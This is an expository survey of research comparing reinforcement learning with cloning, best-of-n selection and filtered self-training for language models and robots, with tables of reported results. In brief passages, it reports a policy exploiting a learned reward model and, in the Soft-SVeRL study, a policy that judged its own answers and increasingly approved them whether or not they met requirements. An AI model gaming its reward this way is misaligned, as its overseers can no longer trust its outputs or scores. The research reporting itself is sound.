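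In 2025, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported that models trained by reinforcement learning do better at small $k$, while the models they started from catch up at large $k$. They concluded that training mostly makes existing solutions more likely. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same pattern on 120 competition problems, with a 4-billion-parameter model that had not been through supervised fine-tuning:

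| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid of the two | 19.0% | 41.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school-level problems that a smaller model got right only after training. The original model had solved all of them within 64 attempts.

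This roughly matches what the formula for the best KL-penalised policy predicts. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, correct answers become more probable, but an answer with zero probability stays at zero. In theory pass@k should never fall, so when it does, the cause is imperfect training. For example, the network may lose rare solutions to one problem while it learns to solve another.

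"Making existing solutions more likely" can still involve a lot of learning. Zhang and colleagues tried to get the same gain without training, by sampling in a way that favours whatever is already most probable under the original model. This brought no consistent improvement on the competition problems. They then built the hybrid in the table, which samples from the original model except where the two models differ on the most likely next token, when it uses the trained model's choice. The hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model and recovered about 90% of the gain on single attempts. Forcing the original model to write "Wait" at set points, as the trained model often does, cut its accuracy by more than half. The trained model had evidently learned which choice to make at particular moments, which a general habit of hesitating could not replace.

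The hybrid also solved more problems in 256 attempts than the trained model. Its lead over the original model could be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that reinforcement learning produced solutions the original model could never reach.

Researchers on the other side of the dispute argue that training has often been too short. ProRL, a 2025 study, reported that prolonged reinforcement learning extends the range of problems a model can solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* supports a modest version of this claim. It attributes most of the gain from short training to better formatting of answers, and finds a small but real improvement in reasoning after longer training.

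Adding a little more imitation may work better than training for longer. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) three times took 20 problems that gave almost no training signal because the model hardly ever solved them, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the starting models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The new solutions came at least partly from the teacher, so this is consistent with the view that reinforcement learning alone mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

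It is unclear how far these findings carry over to learned rewards, because a learned reward can also raise the probability of wrong answers. The robot that learned to push a banana isn't clear evidence either way, since its clone already succeeded 63% of the time. For long tasks, it may not matter much whether practice teaches new skills or makes existing ones more reliable. If a robot gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task in about 1% of attempts. If practice raises each step to 99%, it completes the task 82% of the time, even though it has learned no new steps.

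## The second stage against cheaper alternatives

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good behaviour more frequent, a cheaper method might achieve the same result. Developers could collect more demonstrations, have the policy make several attempts and keep the best, or fine-tune the policy on its successful attempts.

OpenAI tried some of these in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an early web-browsing system. They trained GPT-3 to answer questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model typed commands into a text-only browser to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, then wrote a paragraph-length answer that cited its quotes. People recorded about 6,200 demonstrations with the same browser and made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers.

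The researchers trained a clone on the demonstrations and a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. They then used the reward model for PPO with a KL penalty, as for the Reddit summaries, and separately for best-of-n, in which the clone answers the same question up to 64 times and the reward model picks the answer to show.

The table gives human preferences for the models with 175 billion parameters, counting ties as half. Nakano and colleagues compared only best-of-n directly with the demonstrators, so the other two figures in the last column are estimates that assume the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly.

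| Method | Preferred to the clone | Preferred to the demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | – | about 37% (estimate) |
| Reinforcement learning | 58% | about 45% (estimate) |
| Best-of-64 | 68% | 56% |

### Why selection won, and what it costs

Both methods used the same reward model, so the difference must come from how they used it. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. Web search is unpredictable, and a model with 64 tries can visit many more sites and then keep the answer that scores highest. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from clones and best-of-n, so it may have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit than for best-of-n. PPO also needs careful tuning, while best-of-n needs almost none.

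Applying best-of-n to the policy trained by reinforcement learning gave little improvement over applying it to the clone. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so best-of-n has fewer distinct answers to choose from. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n also both favour answers that the same reward model overrates.

Choosing the best of 64 answers takes 64 complete browsing sessions per question, each with up to 100 commands, and the returns diminish quickly. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4 answers is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77 above, and the best of 64 is 2.34 above. Each step requires four times as many sessions as the one before. Nakano and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computation per question, a moderate amount of selection usually worked best. Their efficient combinations were 4 answers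 from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion, and 64 from the largest.

Reinforcement learning takes more compute up front but adds none to each answer. Best-of-64 writes 63 extra answers per request, so after about 16,000 requests it has written a million extra answers, as many as each of Stiennon and colleagues' policies wrote in training. Updating the network takes further compute, but a popular chatbot would still get enough requests to make up for it very quickly.

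Selection also works only if the system can make several attempts before committing to one. A robot can't fold the same shirt 64 times and keep the best result. Q-Planning avoids this problem by scoring proposed movements before the robot carries them out.

### What more demonstrations would have bought

The summarisation experiments left open whether people's time is better spent on demonstrations or comparisons, but the WebGPT figures allow a rough answer. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, so the demonstrations took roughly 1,550 hours in total and the comparisons 3,600.

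Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the clone's score by about 0.13 points, as measured by a separate reward model. On the Bradley–Terry scale, people would prefer the better clone over the original 53% of the time. Matching the 58% from reinforcement learning would take about two and a half doublings, or some 7,000 more hours of demonstrations, and matching best-of-64 would take nearly six, or about 85,000 hours.

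On these numbers, comparisons were a much better use of people's time. But the estimate assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data, and Nakano and colleagues measured it only on fractions of the demonstrations they had. In the simulated block-pushing tests, a clone trained on eight times as many demonstrations also did worse than one that had practised briefly.

A poorly tuned clone can also make the second stage look much more useful than it is. Nakano and colleagues closed much of the gap they had first seen between cloning and reinforcement learning just by tuning how many times the clone went through the demonstrations and how randomly it chose its words.

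### Cloning the policy's own successes

The third alternative is often called *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. The policy makes several attempts at each task, and a checker or reward model discards the poor ones. The policy then trains on the rest with the ordinary cloning loss. Developers can repeat this with new attempts from the improved policy.

Filtered cloning is similar to reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy gradient uses the reward itself in place of the advantage. Wrong answers then contribute nothing to the gradient, so only the cloning update on the correct answers remains. The methods differ when filtered cloning reuses old attempts for many updates, or when reinforcement learning subtracts the average reward, so that failures make the actions that led to them less probable.

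In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on mathematics problems, with a computed reward for a correct final answer. In every round, they drew four new attempts at each of 1,024 problems. By the end, filtered cloning performed almost as well as GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. It learned faster over the first 100 to 200 rounds, but its answers soon became less varied and GRPO overtook it.

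*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) found a much larger gap. The problems were number puzzles, such as taking the whole numbers from 7 to 32, keeping the multiples of 7, multiplying each by 3 and applying several further steps. A program computed the reward here too. In the main runs, filtered cloning used a single batch of attempts from the untrained model, while GRPO drew new attempts at each of its 300 steps.

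| Test | Before training | Filtered cloning, one batch | Filtered cloning, new attempts each round | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters (Xiong and colleagues) | 23.6% | – | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, 3 billion parameters (Xiong and colleagues) | 13.1% | – | 27.6% | 28.4% |
| Number puzzles, 4 billion parameters (Chaudhry) | 67.3% | 66.9% | 70.1% | 77.8% |

The mathematics figures for filtered cloning come from an improved version that uses PPO's limit on large updates. The plain version reached 52.3% with the larger model. On the puzzles, training ran for only three rounds, which closed about 30% of the gap between one batch and GRPO.

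Poor tuning of filtered cloning probably doesn't explain the gap on the puzzles. Chaudhry tried nine settings for filtered cloning on each set of training problems and only one recipe for GRPO. GRPO made more attempts in the table's comparison, but it also led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other problem sets where both methods made the same number.

GRPO's advantage came mostly from hard problems. On the hardest third of the test, the untrained model got 29% right, filtered cloning with one batch got between 23% and 30%, and GRPO got between 41% and 58%. Part of the reason may be how the methods weight correct solutions. Suppose a policy gets one attempt in eight right on a hard problem and seven in eight on an easy one. Filtered cloning then trains on seven times as many solutions to the easy problem. GRPO gives the single success on the hard problem seven times the weight of each success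 on the easy one, so the successes on each problem have the same total weight.

In one of Chaudhry's training sets, a third of the problems were hard, but they supplied only 7% of the solutions that filtered cloning kept. Limiting the number of solutions per problem might therefore have narrowed the gap. However, Xiong and colleagues found that GRPO's rescaling of rewards made little difference in their tests. They attributed most of GRPO's lead over a simpler policy-gradient method to its ignoring problems where every attempt fails.

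The results are compatible. Xiong and colleagues drew on about 860,000 problems and kept generating new attempts, while Chaudhry trained on at most 100 problems. Chaudhry did not test filtered cloning with new attempts at every step, and doing so might have closed more of the gap. Training on one batch of old attempts seems to be a poor substitute for reinforcement learning, but filtered cloning with frequent new attempts may be nearly as good.

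Learning from failures may help robots more. In Q-Planning's real-robot tests, a value model that also learned from failures did much better than cloning only the successful attempts.

Chaudhry's puzzles also show a limit of best-of-n. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the untrained model solved 98% of them at least once, slightly more than the models trained with GRPO. Picking out the correct answers would therefore have easily beaten GRPO's single attempts. But the program identified correct answers by comparing them with a known solution, which a user with a new problem doesn't have. Best-of-n needs a way to score answers every time someone uses the system, while reinforcement learning needs one only during training. A learned reward model can do the scoring in both cases, as long as there is a generation–verification gap.

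### When demonstrations leave little to gain

In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (November 2026), Sagtani and Garg found that imitation produced nearly all the improvement on a set of tasks they built about diagnosing failed AI training runs. Each task shows the model faulty settings and extracts from logs. The model has to name the fault, calculate some quantities and correct the settings. A program computes the reward by marking each part separately, which allows partial credit.

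A model with 3 billion parameters was trained on 1,200 demonstrations, then with 60 steps of GRPO. The table gives average scores out of 1.

| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks with new wording and variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Cloning | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.858 |

Sagtani and Garg chose the task types for their main comparison beforehand. For these, reinforcement learning after cloning added 0.22 percentage points on the hard set, which could easily be chance. It added 0.33 points on the tasks with new wording and variants, where the 95% confidence interval only just excluded zero.

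The clone was still about 17 points short of the maximum score on the hard tasks. Sagtani and Garg suspect that its remaining mistakes were too consistent. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks where it fell short of full marks, three attempts got exactly the same score, which would give GRPO nothing to learn from. This explanation is plausible but untested. Building tasks on which the clone succeeds only some of the time would be one way to check it.

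The demonstrations were also unusually good. They came from the program that generated the tasks, so they were always correct and cost almost nothing, whereas human experts would have made mistakes and needed to be paid. The reinforcement learning was short and conservative. It gained only 1.6 points on the hard tasks even when it started from the untrained model, which had plenty of room to improve. The results strongly support collecting good demonstrations first, but they are weak evidence about what longer reinforcement learning could add.

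The study also shows that a comparison with the untrained model can easily overstate the benefit of the second stage. On the tasks with new wording and variants, the full method gained 51.8 points, but 51.5 of those came from cloning. InstructGPT's win rate over GPT-3 has the same problem.

### A learned judge against a larger teacher

Demonstrations can also come from a stronger model. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) compared copying such a model with reinforcement learning on a learned reward. The policy, Command R7B, had to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel".

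For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with 20 billion parameters, then checked the policy's answer against each item. The reward rose with the share of items the answer met. The supervised alternative trained the same policy on answers written by GPT-OSS-120B, which is six times as large as GPT-OSS-20B.

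| Training | Instruction following (IFEval) | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 73.9% | 87.6% | 35.7% |
| Supervised training on the larger model's answers | 81.9% | 83.6% | 31.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with the learned judge | 84.2% | 89.6% | 39.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with exact rules | 88.9% | 87.8% | 36.8% |

IFEval checks answers with fixed rules instead of a learned judge, so the improvement in the third row can't come from exploiting the judge's mistakes. The last row shows what the policy could achieve if a program computed the reward with the same kind of rules. Errors in the checklists and the judge's verdicts therefore lower the score by almost five points.

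Copying the larger model still gave about four fifths of the improvement in instruction following. But it made the policy worse at mathematics, which the training prompts did not cover, while reinforcement learning made it slightly better. Dash and colleagues suggest that copying another model's text can overwrite existing skills, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts answers the policy already gives. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the other two tests are stronger evidence.

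Reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised training depended on the judge. When GPT-OSS-20B gave a single verdict on the whole answer instead of using the checklist, reinforcement learning reached 80.8% on IFEval, slightly below supervised training. When a fixed copy of the starting policy was the judge, reinforcement learning brought no improvement.

Dash and colleagues also let the policy judge its own answers during training, in a method they call Soft-SVeRL. Without safeguards, its IFEval score fell to 55%, apparently because the policy increasingly approved its own answers whether or not they met the requirements. With safeguards, including extra training on labelled examples of good and bad answers, the score reached 77%. The result that beat supervised training therefore needed a separate judge.

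A stronger supervised baseline would have used the same checklists to discard the larger model's worst answers before copying the rest. Dash and colleagues do not report trying this. Their comparison shows that a learned reward can beat plain copying of a stronger model, but copying only the filtered answers might have narrowed the gap.

### Conditions that favour reinforcement learning

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) gives some theoretical guidance on when a reward should help policies that learn only from recordings. The analysis assumes that the total reward for a task is at most 1, as when success earns 1 and failure 0.

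Let $C$ measure how badly the recordings under-represent the best behaviour. It is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes some action in some situation and how often that pair appears in the recordings. If the recordings come from the best policy itself, $C$ is 1. With $S$ possible situations, a task of about $H$ steps and $N$ recorded steps, the expected shortfall from the best policy is at most roughly

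$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C-1)H}{2} + \frac{SH}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } \sqrt{\frac{CSH}{N}} + \frac{CSH}{N}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Take 1,000 situations, a task of 100 steps and 10 million recorded steps. With perfect recordings, the limit is 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for reinforcement learning. If $C$ rises to just 1.01, the limit for cloning jumps to 0.51, while the one for reinforcement learning stays at 0.11. More recordings of the same quality can't bring cloning below 0.50, because its first term doesn't depend on $N$.

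These are worst-case limits, so they don't predict the results of any particular experiment. But they suggest that cloning is the better choice when demonstrations are nearly perfect, as in the training-run study. Kumar and colleagues also proved that with perfect demonstrations, no method can do much better than cloning unless the task has some helpful structure.

One such structure is a small number of *critical* situations. A robot can approach a cup in many ways, but it has to close the gripper correctly. During the approach, reinforcement learning can use the reward to pick any good action, while cloning uses data to match one person's exact choices. Reinforcement learning can also be better when the system starts from different situations than the demonstrator did.

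Noisy recordings of long tasks also favour reinforcement learning, provided they cover what the best policy would do. The theoretical limit for reinforcement learning then grows with the square root of the task's length, while the limit for cloning perfect demonstrations grows with the length itself. Filtering out the worst recordings before cloning can help, but it leaves less data and doesn't change how the limit grows.

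Kumar and colleagues tested this on simulated robot tasks in which a program supplied the demonstrations and success determined the reward. The noisy recordings came from a less reliable version of the same program and included failures. All three methods had the same amount of data.

| Task | Cloning good demonstrations | Reinforcement learning on good demonstrations | Reinforcement learning on noisy recordings |
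|---|---|---|---|
| Move an obstacle, open a drawer, grasp an object | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close one drawer, open another, grasp an object | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open a drawer, grasp an object | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

Mistakes in the data were evidently useful, because they showed which actions to avoid and how to recover. However, reinforcement learning and cloning were about equally good when trained on human demonstrations of four tasks for a simulated hand. Reinforcement learning was also often no better than cloning until the researchers tuned it carefully.

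Kumar and colleagues point out that developers can get noisy recordings by running a clone and saving its attempts, as in RECAP and Q-Planning.

Driving also has long easy stretches and a few moments that decide whether the car crashes. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, researchers at the self-driving company Waymo trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of human city driving, using a simple hand-written reward based on collisions and leaving the road. They combined cloning and reinforcement learning in the same updates instead of running one after the other.

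The researchers grouped their test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy groups, which resembled most of the recorded driving. In the hardest group, the combined method had over 38% fewer safety events than imitation alone. An average over ordinary traffic could easily hide this difference because hard situations are rare.

Imitation and reinforcement learning both help in familiar situations, but the policy can still learn from the reward when the recordings contain no example to copy. Two simple rules were enough because the policy learned the rest of good driving, which is much harder to write down, by imitating people.
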